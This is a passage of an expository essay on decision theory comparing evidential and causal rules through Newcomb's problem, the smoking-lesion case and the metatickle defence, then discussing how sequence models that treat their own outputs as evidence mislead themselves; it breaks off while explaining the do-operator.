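# Predicting the results of one's own acts: which facts about oneself a decision-maker should hold fixed

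## Three ways to predict what an act will bring about

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between acts when she is unsure what will follow from them. In the usual method, she lists the possible results of each act, judges how probable each result would be if she performed the act, multiplies each result's value by that probability, and adds up the products. The sum is the act's expected utility, and she should choose an act with the highest expected utility. Philosophers broadly accept this method but disagree about how to interpret "if she performed the act". When an agent imagines acting differently, she must also decide what else would be different, which might include facts about herself such as her desires, her habits, and the condition of her brain.

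Suppose a decision-maker prefers vanilla to chocolate and wonders what would happen if she ordered chocolate. She could imagine ordering it with her tastes unchanged, and expect to be mildly disappointed. Or she could reason that people who order chocolate generally like it, and expect to enjoy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* advises keeping basic desires constant while imagining the different acts. It also gives the example of a person at the edge of a cliff, who should not tell herself that if she were to jump she would have a parachute. Deciding what to hold fixed is easy in these two cases, but it is harder when the agent cannot observe the fact in question, and harder still when the fact leaves her no room to act otherwise.

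### Evidence and influence

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Cr(B | A) is the credence in B given A, and it equals the credence in A and B together divided by the credence in A. (An agent who gives A no credence at all therefore has no such number, which will matter below.)

Conditional credences seem to be what a decision needs. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying would waste an evening whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying affects it. If her credence that she will pass is 0.9 given that she studies and 0.2 given that she does not, then on the chapter's utilities studying has the higher expected utility, 0.1 against −0.6.

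But a conditional credence measures how good a sign one thing is of another, even if it doesn't cause the other. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, compares two reports, "I observed the barometer at this reading" and "I set the barometer to this reading". Only the first is evidence about an incoming storm. Air pressure is a common cause of the needle's position and the storm, which means it influences both and so correlates them although neither causes the other. Someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the needle, so the pressure is said to *screen off* the needle from the storm.

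Pearl writes the second report as do(A), meaning that something outside the system sets A and overrides whatever normally produces it. An act can be treated either way, because the agent brings it about, but so do her desires and her brain, which makes the act evidence about them.

### One formula with different weights

Let A be an act, B a possible result, and s a state of the world, which may include facts about the agent herself. The act must not influence s, and s must account for every common cause of A and B, so that once s is given, any remaining connection between A and B is due to A's effect on B. Statisticians call these conditions the back-door criterion. For causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) states that nothing in s may be downstream of the act and that s must block every path from the act to the result that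 starts with an arrow pointing into the act. To block such a path, s can include either the common cause itself or a link in the chain between the common cause and the result.

With s in hand, there are three predictions to compare:

Evidential: Cr(B | A) = Σₛ Cr(s | A) × P(B | A, s)

Interventionist: Cr(B | do(A)) = Σₛ Cr(s) × P(B | A, s)

Fixed-state: P(B | A, s), for one particular s

The sums run over all possible states s. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, compare the first two methods for an agent who is part of the world she acts on, where s includes information about her that she cannot access when she decides. They write the joint probability of state, act and result as a product of three factors: Cr(s), the probability of the act given the state, and the probability of the result given both. An agent who treats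 her act as evidence keeps all three factors and updates by Bayes' rule, so states that make the act likely gain weight. An agent who treats it as an intervention deletes the second factor, because an act set from outside no longer depends on s, so the weights stay at Cr(s).

Both predictions are therefore averages of the same fixed-state predictions, with different weights. The weights can matter a lot, as some invented figures for the barometer show. Suppose the credence in low pressure is 0.3, and a storm follows low pressure 80% of the time and other pressure 10% of the time, so the fixed-state predictions are 0.8 and 0.1. Suppose also that the needle shows "low" in 90% of low-pressure cases and 10% of the rest. Someone who sees the needle at "low" should raise her credence in low pressure to about 0.79 and expect a storm with probability 0.66. Someone who pushes the needle there should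 keep her credence at 0.3 and expect a storm with probability 0.31.

If she now reads the pressure from a second, reliable instrument and becomes certain of one s, then Cr(s) and Cr(s | A) are both 1. Each sum reduces to a single term, P(B | A, s), which is the fixed-state prediction, so all three predictions agree. Pearl proves a closely related result, that once the direct causes of an event are given, it is superfluous to find out whether an outside intervention brought the event about.

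The agreement holds only if every act remains possible given s. Everitt and colleagues build this into their model as a technical requirement, since an agent cannot condition on an act to which she gives probability zero. The requirement is more than technical when s is a past that already settles what she will do, because every other act is then impossible given s.

The evidential and interventionist predictions also coincide under a less demanding condition. If the act is equally likely in every state, it is no evidence about s, so the weights match even if the agent does not know s. The predictions can therefore differ only if she is ignorant of s and her act is evidence about it. The dispute over which prediction to use is thus largely about access to s, and it would mostly disappear if the agent could look up the relevant facts about herself.

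If Lewis is right in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), a decision-maker cannot look up everything about herself while she is still deliberating. He argues that because she is not yet sure what she will do, she must be unsure of her credences, her utilities, or the standards of rationality she is about to follow.

### Two rules of choice

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news. It computes expected utility with the evidential prediction:

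Value of A under EDT = Σ Cr(result | A) × utility of the result

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act expected to bring about the best results. It uses the interventionist prediction:

Value of A under CDT = Σ Cr(result | do(A)) × utility of the result

Gallow writes in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that a follower of CDT tries to improve the world in which she finds herself, while a follower of EDT gives herself good news about it.

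CDT can also be written without the do-notation. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) have the agent consider what would happen if she performed each act, and weight the possible outcomes by her credences in those counterfactuals. Brian Skyrms's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, first values the act under each full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence, then averages those values using her unconditional credences in the specifications. This is the interventionist sum in different notation. The versions recommend the same acts in any case that meets their background assumptions. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett describes the disagreement between rival decision theories in terms that fit all of them, as a disagreement over what to hold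 fixed while the agent compares her acts.

A defender of CDT holds that an act under her control should not change her beliefs about things the act does not affect, so Cr(s) is the right weight. A defender of EDT replies that if the act is more likely in some states than in others, it gives her information about the state, whatever the causal relation between them, and she should not ignore that information. EDT also does not need the notion of a cause, which philosophers have had great trouble defining. The fixed-state prediction has no decision rule of its own, because using it requires picking an s. An adviser who knew the state would use this prediction.

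### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a very reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that she would take both. She knows all this and that nothing she does now can change what is in the box.

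Here s can be the content of the opaque box. The content does not cause her choice. It does lie on the path that connects her choice to her winnings through whatever the predictor learned about her, and her choice does not influence it, so it meets both conditions. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works the case with a predictor who is right 99% of the time and with utility equal to dollars. Under EDT, one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two boxes are worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, which comes to $11,000. Under CDT the weights do not move with the choice. Write c for the agent's credence that the million is there:

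| | Million is there | Box is empty | Value under EDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 | c × $1,000,000 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 | c × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

Whatever c is, CDT puts two boxes $1,000 ahead.

The conflict can arise even when the predictor is barely better than chance. Lewis calculates that taking one box is better news whenever the credence that the million is there, given that one takes one box, exceeds the credence given that one takes two by more than 0.001. A predictor who is equally reliable about both choices only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues conclude that problems with this structure are fairly common, and mention employers who guess whether a worker is trustworthy and parents who guess what their children intend.

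The main argument for taking both boxes is the *dominance argument*. The first two columns of the table are fixed-state predictions, and in each of them taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. One of these columns describes the actual situation, so the agent can be sure that two boxes would pay more, even without knowing which column it is. The student's mistaken argument had the same form, and the two sides disagree about whether the agent is making the same mistake. Two-boxers say she isn't, because studying influences the exam result but taking a box does not influence what is in it. One-boxers say she is, because the content is no more *probabilistically* independent of the choice than passing is of studying. An act that is better in every column must have a higher average if the same weights are used for both acts. EDT weights the columns differently for each act, so it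 can rank taking one box higher.

The textbook chapter strengthens the two-boxer's case by adding a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice pays more. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent knows her advice in advance. It seems strange to reject advice from someone who has the same aims and more information.

An exercise in the same chapter gives a stranger case. The predictor, now 95% reliable and paying in pounds, threatens to reveal the box's content unless the agent pays £100,000. A follower of EDT should pay. If she saw the content, her choice would give her no further evidence about it, and she would take both boxes, as anyone else would. Refusing to pay is therefore a sign that she will take both boxes, which is worth £51,000 on average, while paying and then taking one box is worth £850,000. A two-boxer will see her paying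 so much to stay ignorant of s as a reason to distrust EDT.

One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take two nearly always leave with a thousand, and that the only goal in the problem is to get as much as possible. They ask why two-boxers aren't rich if theirs is the rational choice. Lewis, a two-boxer, replies that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, since by the time they chose "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The chapter compares people who fly business class, who are richer than people who fly economy, but not because they fly business class.

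Lewis concedes that this reply does not refute the one-boxer. It would be neutral between the two sides only if, for any theory of rationality, a predictor could openly reward people who violate it. Lewis tries to construct such a predictor for EDT, one who announces a million for whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. But a convincing announcement would make that choice the best news, and so rational under EDT, which means no such predictor is possible. The two sides can therefore continue to disagree about whether the winnings support one-boxing, and Lewis calls the result a standoff.

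Newcomb's problem does not take the matter further, partly because it stipulates that s is hidden. Outside the thought experiment, facts about an agent are hidden to different degrees and relate to her acts in different ways, so an answer that suits one kind of fact may fail for another. A smoker who worries about a harmful gene cannot see the gene, but she may well know her own craving, and that knowledge could screen off her choice to smoke from the gene. A system that predicts text and then reads its own output should perhaps not learn from it as it learns from anyone else's. The large-scale physical state of a brain is real enough to hold fixed, but nobody consults it while deciding. Holding a deterministic past fixed violates the proviso that every act must stay possible. An agent's credence that she will choose a given act, and her leanings as she deliberates, change while she is trying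 to take them into account. How much of s people or trained models can report about themselves is an empirical question.

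## A smoker who may carry a harmful gene: holding known desires fixed

Suppose smoking is harmless, and smokers get cancer more often only because a gene causes both cancer and an urge to smoke. A woman who would enjoy smoking does not know whether she carries the gene, and she wonders whether to abstain. Philosophers often call this case the *smoking lesion* because some versions replace the gene with a brain lesion.

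The gene causes both smoking and the illness, she cannot change whether she has it, and smoking is slightly better for her either way. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, but far fewer people feel torn about it. Eells observes in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) that in such less far-fetched cases almost everyone would favour the equivalent of taking both boxes, which here is smoking. *Egan and Agents* makes a similar point with the philosopher Huw Price's example of a bodily state that precedes migraines and also makes people eat chocolate. Any intelligent person without training in decision theory would say that a migraine sufferer has no reason to give up chocolate. EDT seems to recommend giving it up, and the paper quotes Lewis's complaint that this is "the ostrich's useless policy of managing the news".

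### The chance of cancer

Suppose the probability of carrying the gene is 0.5. The urge to smoke has probability 0.9 with the gene and 0.1 without it. Smoking has probability 0.8 with the urge and 0.2 without it, whether or not the person carries the gene. Cancer has probability 0.8 with the gene and 0.05 without it, whether or not the person smokes.

If the woman knows these figures but cannot tell whether she has the urge, she can start with how likely each kind of person is to smoke:

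Cr(smoke | gene) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Cr(smoke | no gene) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

Because the gene is as likely to be present as absent, Bayes' rule turns these figures round. Her credence that she has the gene should be 0.74 if she smokes and 0.26 if she abstains. The evidential predictions follow:

Cr(cancer | smoke) = 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.05 = 0.605

Cr(cancer | abstain) = 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.05 = 0.245

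The interventionist prediction leaves her credence in the gene at 0.5 for both acts:

Cr(cancer | do(smoke)) = Cr(cancer | do(abstain)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425

Suppose that cancer has a value of −100 for her and that smoking has a value of 5 whether or not she has the urge. This is a simplification, and it means the two rules can differ only in the chance of cancer they use. Under EDT, smoking has a value of −55.5 and abstaining has a value of −24.5, so EDT recommends abstaining. Under CDT, the values are −37.5 for smoking and −42.5 for abstaining, so CDT recommends smoking.

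The evidential figures are good for some purposes. For example, an insurer who learned only that she smokes should put her chance of cancer at 0.605. The dispute is about whether she should use the same figures to make her own choice about smoking.

Now suppose she can tell that she has the urge. Of people with the urge, 90% carry the gene, and 80% smoke whether they carry it or not. Her choice therefore adds nothing to what she has already learned from the urge:

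Cr(cancer | smoke, urge) = Cr(cancer | abstain, urge) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725

The gene affects the act through the urge, so the urge can serve as the state s in the formulas for the three predictions. Once she knows she has the urge, all three predictions equal 0.725, and EDT recommends smoking, which has an expected utility of −67.5, against −72.5 for abstaining. If she knew that she had no urge, all three would equal 0.125, and EDT would still recommend smoking. Feeling the urge was bad news, since it raised her chance of cancer from 0.425 to 0.725, but she has no reason to think that abstaining would lower it.

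### From the urge to the metatickle

Philosophers call a felt sign of this kind a *tickle*. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the idea with someone facing Newcomb's boxes who feels a tickle in her left little finger exactly when the million is there. She knows what is in the box before she chooses, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. The smoker's urge is a weaker sign, since one in ten people who feel it lack the gene. The same reasoning still applies if, once the smoker knows about the urge, smoking gives no further evidence about the gene.

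A defence of EDT that relied on such feelings would work only where the common cause produces one. Eells wanted a defence that worked for every rational agent, and he proposed that such an agent always has a substitute, the *metatickle*, which is a proposition describing her current beliefs and desires. He assumes that the gene can make a rational person smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires in light of which smoking is the best act. He also assumes that she believes this about herself.

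Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, derives the conclusion for the smoking gene line by line. With T for the metatickle, the argument runs as follows:

1. The gene affects her choice only through her beliefs and desires. Given T, she is therefore as likely to smoke with the gene as without it: Cr(smoke | T, gene) = Cr(smoke | T, no gene).
2. She knows what she believes and desires, so her credence in T is 1 and T can drop out of the equation: Cr(smoke | gene) = Cr(smoke | no gene).
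3. Probabilistic independence is symmetrical. If the gene is no evidence about smoking, smoking is no evidence about the gene: Cr(gene | smoke) = Cr(gene | abstain).
4. Smoking has no connection with cancer except through the gene, so Cr(cancer | smoke) = Cr(cancer | abstain).

EDT then recommends smoking, because smoking is more pleasant and the chance of cancer is the same either way. The same reasoning recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Eells, a two-boxer who wanted to keep the evidential rule, welcomed that result. He argues in the book that EDT in general recommends the same acts as dominance and CDT. If he is right, decision theorists can calculate expected utility without causal notions.

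The argument still relies on causal notions. The agent needs a belief about how the gene works before she can accept step 1, so the causal information is in her beliefs instead of the decision rule. Step 4 also relies on a causal pattern, the *conjunctive fork*, in which a common cause screens off its two effects from each other. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, later defended EDT without assuming this pattern, and concluded that the theory's presuppositions concern rational deliberation and not the nature of causality.

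Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT in *The Logic of Decision*, gave a version of the defence that does not involve a common cause. He argued that a person acts on the credences and desires she has at the end of deliberation, and that by then her act provides no evidence beyond them. Huttegger thinks the most glaring gap in both versions is that they do not adequately explain how those final credences and desires form during deliberation.

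Another problem arises if T implies that smoking is her best act. If she is also certain that she will do what is best, she has zero credence in abstaining, so Cr(cancer | abstain) is undefined. The defence therefore needs some chance that she will not act on her decision. That chance keeps both acts possible, but it also gives the gene another way to influence which one she performs.

### A gene that bypasses her desires

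Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, attacks the defence at this point. He uses Bas van Fraassen's example of two prisoners who think alike. Each must choose whether to inform on the other, and each does better by informing, whatever the other does. Each also believes that he might slip, choosing one act but performing the other, and that if he does, the other prisoner probably slips in the same direction. These slips do not come from beliefs, desires or deliberation, so even if a prisoner knows all of his own perfectly, his act is still evidence about the other's.

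The smoker can be in the same position. Suppose she knows she has the urge, and 80% of people with the urge decide to smoke, with or without the gene. But half of the gene carriers who decide against smoking smoke anyway, perhaps absent-mindedly, while everyone else does what they decided. Among people with the urge, 90% of carriers then end up smoking, compared with 80% of non-carriers. Her chance of cancer is 0.733 if she smokes and 0.664 if she abstains. That gap of about 0.07 is enough for EDT to recommend abstaining again, with an expected utility of −66.4 against −68.3 for smoking.

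According to Armendt, the defence would need a condition he calls *symmetric fallibility* to rule this out. Among gene carriers with her beliefs and desires, deciding to abstain and then smoking must be exactly as probable as deciding to smoke and then abstaining, and the same must hold among non-carriers, so that slips in the two directions cancel out.

Eells and Sober had defended a similar assumption. In the passages that Armendt quotes, they say that an agent should not apply standards of rational decision to a problem if she believes that her act will match the state of the world whatever she decides. They add that when CDT does better than EDT, it does so to the extent that those standards are inappropriate. Armendt replies that only extreme violations of symmetry make an act inevitable. Even if the appropriateness of decision theory were a matter of degree, EDT would still fail in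 problems where decision theory was largely appropriate. Armendt seems to be right. In the example above, a carrier who decides against smoking succeeds half the time, and everyone else does what they decide, so it is worth thinking about what to decide.

A defender of EDT could instead apply the rule to decisions and leave the resulting acts to chance. The smoker's chance of cancer is then 0.725 whether they decide to smoke or to abstain, since only the slips depend on the gene. EDT therefore recommends deciding to smoke. This answers the example but changes what the theory evaluates, and it doesn't help if the gene also influences how people with the same desires decide.

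### A gene that changes how she decides

A gene could make a person more impulsive without changing her desires, so that she acts on the same urge more readily. Suppose that among people with the urge, 85% of carriers smoke but only 35% of non-carriers do, which keeps the overall smoking rate in this group at 80%. A woman who knows that she has the urge, but not how impulsive she is, will put her chance of cancer at 0.767 if she smokes and 0.556 if she abstains. EDT still recommends abstaining by a wide margin, even though she knows her desire perfectly.

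Eells anticipated this. Khan quotes a passage in which Eells assumes the agent believes that the common cause has a negligible influence on how she decides, because whatever made her rational, such as her training and genetic make-up, will overwhelm it. That belief is reasonable if the gene produces only a craving, but less so if it affects self-control. A woman who has read that smokers are more impulsive than other people would be wrong to adopt the belief merely to keep the two theories in agreement.

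The philosopher Paul Horwich raises a similar objection about Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that an agent may know that her choice comes from her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce it. If she doubts that she maximises expected utility, her choice can still be evidence about the prediction. Eells responded in 1984 with a version of the defence in which the agent learns from the course of her own deliberation.

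Another response, from a contributor to the online discussion *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, is that the question of what the smoker should do is ill defined if the lesion affects her ability to reason, because she may be unable to carry out some strategies. This response has the same weakness as Eells and Sober's reply. A gene that removed an option would leave nothing to decide, but carriers in the example abstain 15% of the time, so abstaining is still an option. The discussion also includes the remark that people disagree about whether the smoker can simply check that she enjoys smoking, which helps to explain why they disagree about what she should do according to EDT.

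The simpler repair is to assume that she knows more about herself. If she also knew how impulsive she was, and the gene had no other influence on her, her act would again be no evidence about the gene. The defence therefore works for an agent with *full self-knowledge*, who knows exactly her own beliefs, desires and way of deciding, provided her slips are symmetrical.

### Knowing one's desires imperfectly

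Lewis replied in 1981 that the defence may well work for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes this much self-knowledge, but that decision theory must also serve partly rational agents. Some people do not know their own beliefs and desires, or do not choose according to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Pollock for the same conclusion, that EDT may give such people the wrong advice.

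The smoking case shows how much self-knowledge is enough. Instead of knowing her urge, suppose the woman has a signal of it, perhaps a vague restlessness, which is right 80% of the time and depends only on the urge. Half of all people have the urge, so when the signal indicates one, her credence in it rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Her act is then a second piece of evidence:

Cr(urge | signal, smoke) = (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.941

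Cr(urge | signal, abstain) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

Since the chance of cancer is 0.725 with the urge and 0.125 without it, the evidential prediction is about 0.690 if she smokes and 0.425 if she abstains. Abstaining returns her to the figure she started from because the act is exactly as good a sign of the urge as the signal is, so the two cancel out. Better signals give these results:

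| How often the signal is right | Cancer if she smokes (evidential) | Cancer if she abstains (evidential) | Cancer on either act (interventionist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.605 | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| 80% | 0.690 | 0.425 | 0.605 |
| 90% | 0.709 | 0.540 | 0.665 |
| 99% | 0.723 | 0.702 | 0.719 |
| Always | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 |

Partial access shrinks the gap but does not close it. In Armendt's summary, the defence requires a rational agent to be "fully-enough aware" of her beliefs and desires, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. If avoiding cancer is worth 100 and smoking is worth 5, EDT recommends abstaining until the signal's accuracy reaches nearly 98%. If smoking were worth only 1, even 99% accuracy would not be enough. This is a demanding standard for people, who often misread their own motives.

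Defenders of EDT have several answers. Huttegger treats deliberation as an idealised process, because the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories, not to design rules for agents with limited time and insight. That is a fair way to compare ideals, but it leaves Lewis's question open. It also fits poorly with the first chapter of Eells's own book, where decision theory judges an act relative to the agent's information, whether the agent is ignorant or expert. A woman who is unsure of her own urge lacks one piece of information, and it would be odd if the theory could guide her despite any other gap in her knowledge but not this one.

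Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Eells as saying that a decision theory should also apply to less sophisticated agents, and notes his suggestion that this wish may have helped draw Jeffrey to *ratificationism*. Under that rule, a person should choose an act that still looks at least as good as the others when she supposes that she has finally decided on it. The rule works for a smoker who has no access to her urge. If she supposes that she has decided to smoke, her credence in the gene is about 0.74 whether or not she then carries out the decision, so smoking is better by 5. If she supposes that she has decided to abstain, her credence is about 0.26 either way, and smoking is again better by 5. Only smoking passes the test, and she can work this out without knowing her desires. But this calculation assumes that failing to carry out a decision has nothing to do with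 the gene. The corresponding assumption is false for van Fraassen's prisoners, and by 1983 Jeffrey no longer held that ratificationism solves every problem of this kind.

*Egan and Agents* reports that Price questions the correlation itself, disputing the paper's assumption that the chocolate eater is entitled to a low credence in the pre-migraine state if he abstains. Price's doubt has some merit, because the statistics describe people who ate chocolate or smoked for ordinary reasons, and someone who abstains because of an argument about genes may not resemble them. If that argument would lead a smoker to abstain with or without the urge to smoke, then abstaining is equally likely in both cases and is no evidence about the gene. But if the urge makes her even slightly less willing to accept the argument, some of the correlation remains. To rule that out, she needs to know something about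 her own reasoning, so the problem of self-knowledge returns.

*Egan and Agents* offers a different repair for agents who lack access. The agent supposes first that the hidden feature is present, then that it is absent. If the smoker has the gene, her chance of cancer is 0.8 whatever she does, so the reassuring evidence she expects from abstaining would mislead her. If she lacks it, her chance is 0.05 whatever she does, so the alarming evidence she expects from smoking would mislead her. She needs both pieces of evidence to compare the acts, and she can tell in advance that one of them is misleading. The paper proposes that in such cases she should replace her real conditional credences with fictive ones that are the same for every act. This gives the smoker good advice however little she knows about herself. It also holds the gene fixed while she varies the act, as defenders of CDT have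 always wanted.

### When equal chances are not enough

Smoking is better whether or not the woman has the gene, so if the chance of cancer is the same for both acts, the size of that chance doesn't affect which act is better. Sobel describes a case in which the size of the chance does matter. A cinema-goer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, if and only if there is popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby only if the flash influences him. Going would be a nearly certain sign that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends going. CDT recommends staying in his seat because he is nearly sure there is none.

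Suppose he takes his own inclination into account. He expects to go, because EDT recommends it, so he becomes nearly sure that there is popcorn. Eventually he may be nearly sure of it whether he goes or stays. His act is then no longer evidence about the popcorn, as Eells wanted, but EDT still recommends going to the lobby. Unlike the smoker's 0.725, which came from an urge she really had, his confidence comes only from his own inclination. Sobel concludes that no version of Eells's defence can work here. At the least, the example shows that EDT can disagree with CDT even when acts and states are independent, because the two theories can still use different credences in the states.

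### Smoking and taking one box

The metatickle defence matters less to evidentialists who favour one-boxing, because they don't need screening off to work in Newcomb's problem. Horwich is one, and so is Arif Ahmed, who wrote *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). Ahmed does use the tickle defence to work out what EDT recommends in common-cause cases like the smoking lesion, although Huttegger counts him among those who have found gaps and idealisations in the metatickle argument. Horwich's objection about hidden mechanisms has less force in the smoker's case than in a case with a predictor. The smoker's gene may influence her only through a craving that she can feel, but a predictor may know things about her decision-making that she does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huttegger accepts that EDT and CDT can disagree when a predictor has such knowledge.

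An evidentialist can therefore use the same rule to justify both smoking and taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The gene would affect her choice to smoke through a craving she knows she has, whereas she may not know the fact through which the common cause affects her choice of boxes. But the same rule commits her to abstaining whenever she is unsure enough about her craving, and most people think smoking is the right choice then too.

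## A sequence model that reads its own outputs as evidence: treating the act as an intervention

If a gene influences whether a woman smokes, her smoking is evidence about the gene, and the dispute is over whether she should use that evidence when she chooses. A more basic mistake is to treat an act as evidence when it isn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes how a machine-learning system can make this mistake.

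The system is a *sequence model*, a program that learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Language models, which predict text, are the best-known kind. If the training data record what an expert did, the program can also act by predicting what the expert would do next and doing it. Problems arise when the expert knew something that the records leave out.

### The prize and the frog

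In the paper's minimal example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model's records include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to the expert opening each box, and once the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty.

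Now the model has to choose for itself. It does not know where the prize is, so it picks at random and opens box 1. If it conditions on this choice as though the expert had made it, Bayes' rule gives:

Cr(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The model is therefore certain of success, and it would have been just as certain if it had opened box 2. If it treats the choice as an intervention, its credence about where the prize is stays at 0.5:

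Cr(success | do(opens 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The second answer is correct, because a box picked at random holds the prize half the time. Ortega and colleagues call the first answer a *self-delusion*.

As with the barometer, the two methods agree once the model knows the hidden fact. If it sees that the prize is in box 1, opening box 1 succeeds with probability 1 on either method, and if it sees that the prize is in box 2, opening box 1 fails on either method. (The expert never does this, so the records alone could not supply that prediction. The model has to include a separate statement of what each box yields in each arrangement.)

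Over many rounds, a deluded model can become steadily more confident. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. One arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model imitated this expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm was best. In two of the three runs where it conditioned on its own pulls, it settled on a wrong arm. In one of those two, it pulled arm 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds, although only five rounds paid. In the three runs where it treated its pulls as interventions, it explored more and ended up mostly pulling the best arm.

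Three runs of each kind are few, but the probabilities explain the pattern. Suppose the model starts with a credence of 0.2 in each arm being best and pulls arm 3 first. Its credence that arm 3 is best should then change as follows:

| Result of the first pull | If the model conditions on its pull | If it treats the pull as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 pays | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Arm 3 does not pay | 0.33 | 0.08 |

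A failed pull should count against the arm, but a model that conditions on its own pulls assigns a higher probability to that arm being best. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, while a failure is a third as likely from the best arm as from another. Each failed pull of arm 3 therefore doubles the odds that arm 3, rather than any given other arm, is best. If the model kept pulling arm 3 and never won, it would eventually assign almost all its probability to arm 3 being best.

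The interventionist model uses only the payouts as evidence. In each round, it in effect picks a hypothesis about which arm is best, with probability equal to its current credence in it, and acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. Statisticians call this *Thompson sampling*.

### Words as acts

Ortega and colleagues argue that language models face the same problem in conversation. Suppose a user writes the first word, the model writes the second, and the user writes the third. The user knows things the model doesn't, such as what they mean to say. Only the first and third words are evidence about these hidden facts, because the model wrote the second without access to them. But a model trained only to continue human text treats all three words as evidence. The paper opens with an invented conversation in which a fast-food assistant offers cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's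 correction that the menu has tacos, and then offers cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question.

If the user's words nearly settle the hidden facts, the model makes almost the same prediction whether it treats its own outputs as evidence or as interventions. The predictions can differ greatly when the user's words are ambiguous and the model cannot ask for more information. In the extreme case, the model's own text ends up in the data for its next round of training, which then reinforces the model's errors.

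The paper proposes fixing this in training. The model makes its own choice, and the expert then reveals what she would have done in the same position. Training scores the model on the probability it gave to the expert's choice, but the sequence continues from the model's choice. The model thus learns to predict the expert while treating its own past choices as interventions. The method needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and can respond to whatever the model does. Recordings are not enough, because once the model departs from the recorded choice, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Switching to another recording does not help, since the hidden fact may be different in that one.

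In 2021 the paper called learning from recordings alone an open problem. Its case about language models was an argument from probability theory and not a measurement of any deployed system, so it does not establish how often real systems delude themselves. (How well trained models can predict their own behaviour is a separate empirical question.)

The paper also mentions a parallel in the brain. When the motor system issues a command, it sends a copy to the sensory system, which helps people distinguish their own movements from outside events. Some researchers think this is why people cannot tickle themselves.

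### How the do-operator works

In the prize example, the act did not affect where the prize was, and in the smoking case, smoking did not affect cancer. The do-operator is more useful when an act affects the result and also shares a cause with it. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, describes a case in which smoking does cause cancer, but a gene makes people more likely to smoke and less likely to get cancer, so the two influences cancel exactly in the statistics.

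Some invented figures show how this can happen. Half of all people carry the gene, and 80% of carriers smoke, compared with 20% of non-carriers. The chance of cancer is:

| | Smokes | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the gene | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Does not carry it | 0.42 | 0.30 |

To predict what would happen if a woman smoked, the do-operator works through the causal graph in this order:

1. Write the joint probability as one factor for each variable, given its direct causes. Here the factors are P(gene), P(smoking | gene) and P(cancer | gene, smoking).
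2. Cut the arrow from the gene into smoking by deleting the factor P(smoking | gene), and set smoking to "yes" wherever it appears in the other factors.
3. Keep the credence in the gene at 0.5, because the gene is a cause of the act and not one of its effects.
4. Pass the change downstream to cancer: 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.32.

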